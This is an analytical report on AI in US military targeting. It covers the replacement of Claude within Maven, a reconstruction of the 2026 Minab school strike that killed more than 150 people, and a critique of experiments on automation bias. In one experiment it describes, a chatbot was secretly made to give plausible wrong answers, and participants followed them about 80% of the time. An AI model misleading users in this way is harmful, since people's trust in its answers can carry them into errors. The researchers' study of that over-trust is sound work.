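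Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The exclusion stands for now, and the court had apparently not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

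A model's refusal in the middle of an operation is a serious concern, but refusals are among the easier failures to handle because the analyst knows at once that she has no answer and can turn to a colleague or another tool. She may not notice when a fluent summary is wrong, and an unrestricted model can produce such a summary just as easily as a restricted one.

### How long it took to replace Claude

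Removing Claude took longer than Hegseth had ordered. TVN24 reports that Pentagon staff were still using it in late September for research, analysis and intelligence, and that it was supporting operations against Iran. In October the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Lauren Kahn, who has researched automation bias, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard such tools are to remove once a force has integrated them.

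The change took a little over seven months, less than the 12 to 18 months that press reports had given for recertifying a replacement. That estimate may have been too cautious or have covered more systems than Maven, or the Pentagon may have shortened its testing.

Sankar said that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can run on its own computers without the developer's permission. He said the switch had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Plausibly nothing stopped working, but a new model may summarise reports differently or miss different things without causing an interruption. Analysts who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong must learn this again for the models that replaced it.

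Using several models protects the Pentagon against losing one of them, but all of them reach Maven's users through Palantir. In the early Scarlet Dragon exercises, the Army sometimes gave two or more companies the same task, such as designing the user interface, and it regularly replaced suppliers. Palantir later became the main supplier of the interface and workflow software. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. A single lasting system has advantages, since users need stability and one shared map is more useful than five, but it also means that a dispute with Palantir would be far harder to recover from than the one with Anthropic.

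### What 20 people can do without Maven

How much a small staff loses depends on which part fails. Without a language model, analysts have to read and summarise reports themselves, but they keep the map, the detections and the link to the guns. If image recognition fails, they can still look at pictures themselves, but only a small fraction of them. If the whole platform fails, they lose the map and the connections between sensors, staff and weapons. Probasco says artillery headquarters have easy access to satellite images only through Maven, so they would lose that too.

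Suppose an analyst with Maven spends half of a ten-hour shift, or five hours, weighing evidence. If she lost Maven and went back to spending 97% of her time gathering data, as Cukor estimated, she would have 18 minutes left for analysis. The comparison with 2003 suggests an even larger loss. If 2,000 people using the old methods could handle 300 targets a day (an invented number), 20 people could handle three. The real figure might be higher, because communications have improved since 2003. It might also be lower, because splitting 20 people into three shifts leaves only six or seven on duty, and they may not always include a lawyer, a weapons specialist and an imagery analyst.

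The staff can still do useful work. Observers can report targets by radio, and staff can type fire missions into the artillery system, which is separate from Maven. They can attack fixed sites they have already examined, provided they hold local copies of the target folders and a current no-strike list. They can defend their own troops and put off almost everything else. But they cannot safely keep up the previous pace. If a commander still demanded 300 targets a day, either a long queue would form or staff would approve targets without thinking about them.

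Bringing in more people would take time. The Army may have moved the former staff to other jobs, and those who remain may have lost practice in the manual work. The replacement of Claude is weak evidence of how the Army would cope if it suddenly lost all of Maven during a war, with no replacement ready. In Claude's case, the Pentagon had months of notice, exchanged one component and kept the old one running until others were ready. The Army could test a sudden loss during Scarlet Dragon by switching the platform off halfway through an exercise and counting how many correct nominations the same 20 people still produce.

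## The 2026 Iran campaign and the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. One of the targets that day was a building in Minab, a southern town near the Strait of Hormuz. American records listed the building as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but it had been a primary school for about a decade. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

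The case closely resembles the hypothetical one of the clinic still listed as a barracks. Satellite images, video and lists of the dead show what the building was, what hit it and who died. But the Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly everything known about how the military approved the target comes from anonymous officials.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds and more than twice the daily average Israel reported for its first 35 days in Gaza, though the comparison is rough because armies count targets differently. But Airwars found that no recent American or Israeli campaign had opened with strikes on so many sites, according to the Associated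 Press in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The Pentagon later reported 13,000 targets in the first weeks, according to an account from The Atlantic relayed by 72news.ru in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

A force can prepare for months and then fire at hundreds of fixed sites within hours, so the rate of strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each target. However, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault in the final days of February left less time to finalise targets.

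Planners wanted to hit so many targets at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. A missile launcher or a boat that survives the first hours can move and shoot back. The case for striking at once is much weaker for a building. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* quotes Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under President Biden, who made a similar distinction between haste in response to an attack and a rush to hit pre-planned targets in an operation launched by choice.

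### What AI did and what people decided

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that people approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a digest of other outlets' reports. The statement describes who had formal authority, but not how candidate targets reached the people who approved them.

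Accounts of that earlier stage differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role. He writes that language models scan and summarise documents, and that most military AI looks for unknown or moving targets. A fixed site like the Minab base would have come from a list the United States had compiled over decades. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check them against an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

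These accounts are compatible if "suggested" means that the software selected and ranked sites already in the military's records. In that case, the software helped put the Minab building on the first day's list, although it did not discover or classify the building. It also shortened the work during which someone might have questioned the entry.

### How a naval building became a school

Iran separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). Satellite images from those years show watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. The Washington Post's analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

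The school was one of more than 30 named Shajareh Tayyebeh that served families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the town. The Associated Press found that the school was still in the same walled compound as the base, which may help explain why an analyst looking from above could mistake it for another military building.

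Albergotti calls the changes in the imagery subtle. They may have been subtle to someone who saw a single picture of the whole compound with a military label attached, but anyone who compared a picture from 2013 with one from 2018 had much more evidence. The military had software that could make this comparison and was best suited to spotting the change, though according to the former officials Albergotti interviewed, reviewers would normally request it only after they had noticed an anomaly.

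The simplest check would have been to look for the site in public online sources, which required no imagery. *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis of the strike, notes that the school had been online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An analyst could have searched for it by hand, or a program could have compared the target's coordinates with a public map.

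### The database entry and the analyst's note

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's summary of a June investigation. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

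One analyst noticed that the site had changed and in 2019 recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the database entry.

It is unclear how much the analyst understood. The Los Angeles Times refers to remarks about modifications to the site, while an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. If the note mentioned only new walls and entrances, someone still had to find out what they were for, but if it identified the building as a school, the building should have been on the no-strike list from that day.

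In either case, the note was an independent check that failed because the people choosing targets never received it. A link between the two systems could have shown the note to anyone who opened the entry, and the analyst or a supervisor could have asked the DIA to correct the record. Better image recognition would not have solved this problem, because a person had already recognised what mattered.

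### Warnings that the intelligence was old

The most serious claim about the commanders comes from CNN. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior officers approved strikes, including the one on the school, after bypassing warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the officers did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) retells CNN's account and describes repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence.

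CNN's sources are unnamed, and the form of the warnings matters. Ignoring an alert about this one building would be hard to excuse. A commander would have learned much less from a standard notice attached to hundreds of old entries, because most old entries about naval bases are probably still right. Even so, commanders who could not recheck every entry could have started with buildings near homes and public roads, or postponed strikes on the doubtful ones.

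If the account is correct, a person or program had already identified the general problem and people with authority decided to go ahead, which is different from automation bias. It also suggests that a warning about the age of a record achieves little if commanders can dismiss it without anyone looking at the site.

### From the target list to approval

The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list because it defends the Strait of Hormuz and has sometimes disrupted traffic there. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates. The site came out as a recommended target for the first day, people involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg.

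Several groups of people could still have removed the target. The former officials Albergotti interviewed said that human reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They were describing usual practice, which is weak evidence that anyone looked closely at Minab. Intelligence agencies could also have vetted the target, an optional step under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review its targets, The Decoder writes, but it is not clear whether it requested this vetting.

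Military lawyers were less likely to find the mistake. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have exposed it, because a Guard naval building is a lawful target. To catch it, a lawyer would have needed a reason to doubt the label.

According to NDTV, the New York Times reported in June that the images staff used were seven years old and did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown it, since Bloomberg's reporters found painted walls, a football pitch and play markings in a commercial image from 2018. The staff's images may have been older than reported, or not sharp enough. Or they may have shown the school without anyone recognising it, in which case a newer image would have helped only if someone had asked what the building was for.

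International law requires attackers to do everything feasible, given the time and resources available, to verify that a target is military. Just Security argues that relying on data several years old is hard to reconcile with this duty when the target is a fixed site whose conversion is visible in unclassified images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

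### The strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 that morning. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably in the school. When the news reached Minab, staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing. A resident told the Associated Press that one father took his ten-year-old son to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

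Bellingcat, which investigates using public images and data, located a video that shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school that day. The United States is the only party to the war known to use Tomahawks, as The Intercept (2026) and others have reported. This is strong evidence against President Trump's statement in June that he did not think American forces had hit the school.

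The number of missiles is less certain. The Los Angeles Times reports two and Just Security three. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself, but found that the attack had struck at least five buildings in the compound.

According to Just Security, some children survived the first impact, and the principal moved them to a prayer room that the second missile hit. Someone watching live video might have been able to react, if the crews could still divert the remaining missiles. But the order of events remains in doubt, because Just Security reports that the calls to parents came after the first missile, while the Associated Press and Airwars found that the school called because of the news from Tehran. Live video from before the attack could have been more useful, because it might have shown children in the yard.

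### How many people died

A hospital in Minab had at least 108 bodies by the end of the day, and doctors warned that this was probably an undercount. Later totals vary.

| Source | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, cited by the Associated Press | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name: 123 children and 34 adults |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 of them children |
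| The Public's Radio | At least 165 | Describes many of the dead as children |
| Iranian state media, cited by the Associated Press | 168 | Total reported soon after the strike |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Particle.news | About 175 to 180 | Digest of early coverage |

Airwars' count is the most reliable because it consists of people identified by name and age. All the children it identified were 13 or younger. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars also estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

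Sources give 168 both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed, which cannot both be right. Nobody has published a complete list of the dead, but Airwars' work fits 168 as the total much better. Iran has made the number a symbol. Its football team wore it on pins at the World Cup, and its negotiators with the United States called themselves "Minab 168", so officials had little incentive to revise it.

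### Were people or AI to blame?

On 18 March, Albergotti published the case against blaming AI. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said these people had missed the changes at the site or had not recorded them in the right place. Software that searched the internet or compared images might have caught the mistake, so on this view the military had used too little AI.

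Much of this is sound. The wrong label was older than Maven, and American forces made a similar error in 1999, long before they had such software. They bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder.

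Six months later, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation also blamed old intelligence, but they told Bloomberg that the shortened schedule, the cuts to civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI had contributed too. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target, though it is not clear why.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but added that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract.

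Palantir's reply and the officials' criticism can both be right, because software can work exactly as its supplier specified while its users rely on it for something it does not do. Such reliance would be an error of omission, much like the Israeli commanders' trust in sensors on the Gaza border that raised no alarm. The mistake in Minab would have been worse if no part of Maven checked for old data, because the lack of a warning would then have been no evidence that the data was current.

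Sources disagree about whether Maven could have checked the intelligence behind the target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such systems already include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks, and that the failure lay in how the military had set them up. But a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir built new capabilities after the strike, which re-examine the intelligence behind a target and have already caught some anomalies. Either Maven had no such function before the strike and staff were relying on a check that did not exist, or it had one that somebody should have switched on.

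Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight than Albergotti's on this point because they took part in the investigation and spoke after it was largely complete. Albergotti's were mostly outsiders describing normal practice less than three weeks after the strike. But Bloomberg's sources are also unnamed, and military officials may prefer an explanation that puts part of the blame on a contractor's product. The sources said only that "some" personnel relied too much on Maven, and did not say whether any of those people had handled the Minab target.

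The evidence allows for both human and AI causes. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions at unprecedented speed and scale, leaving fewer opportunities to verify it. This explanation fits the reporting best, though the administration also reduced those opportunities by setting the schedule, which Maven made possible.

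The outdated database record looks like the main cause of the strike on the school. Speed and misplaced trust in Maven help explain why nobody discovered the error in time. If the database had listed the site as a school, it would almost certainly have come off the target list. Without Maven but with the same deadline, staff would probably have prepared fewer targets, but a Guard naval site might still have been among them. With Maven and another month, they would have had time to check again, though the military had already failed to correct the entry for years.

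### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such harm, including one at Central Command. The teams mapped where civilians lived and worked around a target, estimated how many were present and developed ways to attack with less risk to them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut their staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the investigation attributed this to both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. A review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

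Wes Bryant, who worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike list. The Pentagon had set up the center at the direction of Congress.

In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. That is plausible for a whole year of operations but less certain for Minab alone. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The wrong entry had also survived the years when the programme was growing.

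A civilian-harm review would still have been the most promising of the missing checks. Target developers look for a building's military purpose, and the old label supplied one. Someone mapping the civilian surroundings looks for where people live, work and go to school, and may use sources that the others do not. But the one person left could have reviewed only a few of the more than 1,000 targets in a day, even if commanders had wanted it.

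The Intercept reports that at a press conference on 2 March, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" and called the campaign the most lethal and precise in history. Precision could not protect the children at the Minab school, because the missiles appear to have hit the location the military targeted.

### The investigation and the war crimes dispute

Some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. Within a week the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which determine whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third stage, analysts review all available images and other intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered that review as of early July, though his sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike.

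A US official said the Pentagon had meant its separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, to replace the third stage. Another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time. This source thought senior leaders feared a repeat of the previous year, when a third-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims of success.

The general submitted the findings to Central Command in April. The official said the later delay was due to a need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers.

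In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They wrote in their report, which is not binding, that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target in Minab and that its failure "went beyond negligence".

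When only preliminary findings were known, Just Security doubted that a war crimes prosecution would succeed. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent, and a mistake based on old records does not meet that requirement. Just Security considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge because it requires only negligence.

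CNN's later report about bypassed warnings strengthens the case for dereliction and may also support the UN investigators' view that the failure was worse than negligence. But no public evidence shows that a commander knew the building was a school, which is different from knowing that the file was old.

### What Congress has required

In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The elections took place on 3 November, and on 22 November 72news.ru, again relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the cause of the strike.

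Congress has tried to force publication of the final report through the annual defence policy bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel its release. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) describes a provision that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon hands over certain information.

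The bill had not become law by mid-November. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its own. Staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, will have to start again.

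The House provision also has a gap, because its 30 days begin only when the report is complete. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, though officials have for months described it as nearly finished. The Senate's limit on travel money would apply pressure regardless of when the report is completed.

The delay also affects officers who are still choosing targets. Cohen's sources said Central Command has allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews, although the material could help commanders avoid further mistakes. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 279* reported that American forces were still striking Iranian air defence and missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz in early December.

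## Experiments on over-trust, distrust and loss of skill

Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but no public evidence shows how many relied on it to do so. Researchers cannot calculate such a rate from accidents, but they can measure one in experiments, where they know the right answer, decide when the machine gives a wrong one, and count how often people follow the wrong answer. The experimental tasks, however, are much simpler than choosing a target.

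### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds to answer, and the pictures hid some of the aircraft's features. In most of these rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and respondents could keep their answer or switch. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

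Horowitz and Kahn also scored respondents on what they knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores switched their answers about 20% of the time after advice from the algorithm. The rate was 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their interpretation, novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know it well come closest to relying on it appropriately.

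But switching is sometimes the right choice, because it can replace a wrong answer with a right one. Many respondents were also close to guessing. They averaged 53% correct during practice, against 50% by chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by accepting another answer. The curve is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who trusts it too much.

The appendix, which separates helpful switches from harmful ones, provides better evidence for the theory. Among respondents who had done badly during practice, only about half of the switches made by those with little AI background went from wrong to right, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. Few respondents reached the top of the scale, though, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

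The adviser's reputation also affected how often people switched. They switched most often when the adviser was a fully trained human analyst, but they preferred a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained human. If soldiers share that preference, they may trust unfinished software too much.

### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger.

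The cadets changed their answers less often than the comparison group. They also responded to what they heard about an adviser's testing, switching after 8.5% of recommendations from advisers described as fully trained and 4.6% from those described as still in training. The comparison group switched at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference to either group.

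Both kinds of adviser in the experiment were wrong equally often, so the description did not reflect a difference in accuracy. The cadets' behaviour looks sensible because a tested system would normally deserve more trust.

Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. After adjusting for factors such as age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

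### Why the error rates double

The second pair of figures is about twice as high as the first, mainly because it has a different denominator. Each person completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the experiment included AI advice. That should give about 524 easier trials with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the 516 and 1,592 that the researchers report. The lower percentages therefore seem to cover all of these trials, including those where the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow.

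The adjusted rates cover only trials with wrong advice. The algorithm was wrong about half the time, so dividing the number of mistakes by half the number of trials should give roughly the same rates.

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same mistakes as a share of wrong-advice trials, assumed to be half | About 8% | About 18% |
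| Adjusted estimate for wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Same rejections as a share of right-advice trials, assumed to be half | About 89% | About 90% |

The higher pair of rates is more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the software is wrong. Even these rates understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because some people had already chosen the wrong answer and had no need to switch. Cadets were more accurate in practice, so they probably began with more right answers that wrong advice could change, which makes their low rate more impressive.

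### What the aversion figure measures

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials for both groups. They conclude that people reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice, and that the cadets were no less averse than the public. The trial counts cast doubt on both conclusions.

If the algorithm was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, there were about 258 chances to reject correct advice. The study counts 229 rejections, or 89% of those chances. Cadets who were so often right in practice are unlikely to have refused correct advice that often. The 229 probably include cases where a cadet's first answer already agreed with the algorithm. In those cases, the cadet kept the answer because the algorithm had confirmed it, which is the opposite of aversion.

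The cadets' practice scores allow a rough correction. They got 77% right in practice, so about 199 of the 258 first answers may already have matched the correct advice. That would leave about 59 real disagreements, in which cadets kept a wrong answer about 30 times, or roughly half. If these rounds were harder than practice and only 65% of first answers were right, cadets rejected correct advice in about two thirds of disagreements.

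Cadets may therefore still have been too reluctant to accept help, but the 45% figure does not measure how reluctant they were. The nearly identical figure for the public does not show that the two groups were equally reluctant, because they probably began with different numbers of right answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. They could resolve this by counting only the trials in which the advice contradicted that answer. The finding about wrong advice does not have this problem, because a person who switches to a wrong answer must have started with a right one.

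### Did training make the difference?

Defense One (2026) reported the study as reassuring news that cadets "can be trained" to be more sceptical of AI. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers did not train one group of cadets and leave another untrained. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on technology and decision-making probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

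Skill is one of several other differences that could matter. Cadets had scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the comparison group, and people who can do the task have less need of an adviser. Practice scores did not predict mistakes in the adjusted model, but skill may have two opposite effects that cancel out there. Skilled people start with more right answers that they could change to wrong ones, but they also have better reasons to keep those answers.

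Knowledge of AI also did not predict mistakes in the adjusted model, although the cadets scored much higher on it than the public. This fits poorly with the theory that moderate knowledge leads to over-trust and greater knowledge corrects it. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and the cadets three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the aircraft task had not changed. But people's experience of AI that is confident and wrong had changed.

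The cadets made only 20 of the mistakes in question, and a few careless people could account for many of them. The study did not include serving analysts or officers with combat experience. Taking a 12-minute survey is also very different from making decisions at the end of a night shift, when a wrong answer can kill someone. The study could not detect errors of omission because it did not test whether cadets would notice something the software had missed. It therefore provides little evidence about cases like the Gaza border or Minab.

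### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. It used a replica of a military decision-support system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, conducted the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross.

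Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when a strike threatened many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

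It is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to any recommendation from a computer. But soldiers can trust software less than a human officer and still trust both too much. Suppose 60 of every 100 nominations from each source are sound, and staff approve 90 from an officer and 80 from software. They still approve at least 20 unsound nominations from the software. To detect this over-trust, researchers need nominations that they know are wrong.

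The result also conflicts less with the testimony about Lavender than it may seem to, since someone who is sceptical in a survey may still approve names quickly when superiors allow it and want more targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly point out that if an organisation instructs staff, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. They suggest testing this with experiments on teams.

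Smaller studies have also found resistance to machine advice. Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre observed people making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations, whereas earlier work had mostly asked for opinions. Their findings suggest that people do not always give weight to an AI tool's data. In an experiment published by the National Intelligence University (2023), people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. Those who did not accepted the AI's recommendations more readily when the presentation changed each time.

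Expertise therefore seems to protect people from bad advice at the risk of making them ignore good advice. In targeting, this is harmful if the software has correctly classified a building as a school and the analyst overrules it because she is sure the building is a barracks.

### Following a faulty chatbot

The clearest evidence of over-trust comes from civilians solving puzzles. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which people often get wrong by giving the first answer that comes to mind instead of thinking the problem through. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

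The researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. In the first, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, or not at all, and were free to reject its answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

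| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and accurate | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and faulty | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", where people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of using the machine to help them think.

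The 80% overstates how many people the chatbot misled. People working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give, so some participants would have made the same mistakes without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it averages over all the questions, including those for which people never opened the chatbot. If the whole fall came from questions on which they consulted it, faulty advice lowered their accuracy on those questions by about 27 percentage points.

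But the same figures also support using the chatbot. If it is right half the time, participants with access to it average about 51% correct, five points better than people working alone. It needs to be right on only about 36% of the questions for them to do as well as people working alone. Following a fallible machine can therefore be reasonable for people who find the task hard. The benefit is smaller for an experienced analyst who is usually right, because good advice has fewer errors to correct and bad advice can overturn more right answers.

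Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers grew. This is a problem for any approval process that relies on staff to ask for help when they feel unsure, because the machine may make them more confident even when its answer is wrong.

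People who reported more trust in AI followed faulty answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed them less often. The higher scorers resemble the cadets who did well in practice.

### The effect of a 30-second limit

The second experiment added a 30-second time limit. Shaw and Nave expected this to make people rely more on the chatbot because they had less time to think. Accurate advice reduced the harm time pressure did to performance, but faulty advice still made people less accurate.

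This supports both sides of the argument about speed. A tool that is usually right helps most when people have no time to work out the answer themselves, as when a Patriot crew faces a ballistic missile, but rushed users also have little chance to notice when the tool is wrong. Whether an army benefits overall depends on how reliable the tool is in that day's conditions, which is hard to judge in half a minute.

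More time alone does not solve the problem. Participants in the first experiment had no time limit and still accepted most of the faulty answers they received. If a commander gives analysts ten minutes per target instead of three, they may spend the extra minutes reading the software's explanation of its recommendation.

In the third experiment, the researchers rewarded correct answers and told participants after each question how they had done. Performance improved, and participants seem to have surrendered to the chatbot somewhat less, but faulty advice still reduced their accuracy. Targeting staff rarely receive such prompt feedback, though many Ukrainian crews do.

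### Losing a skill

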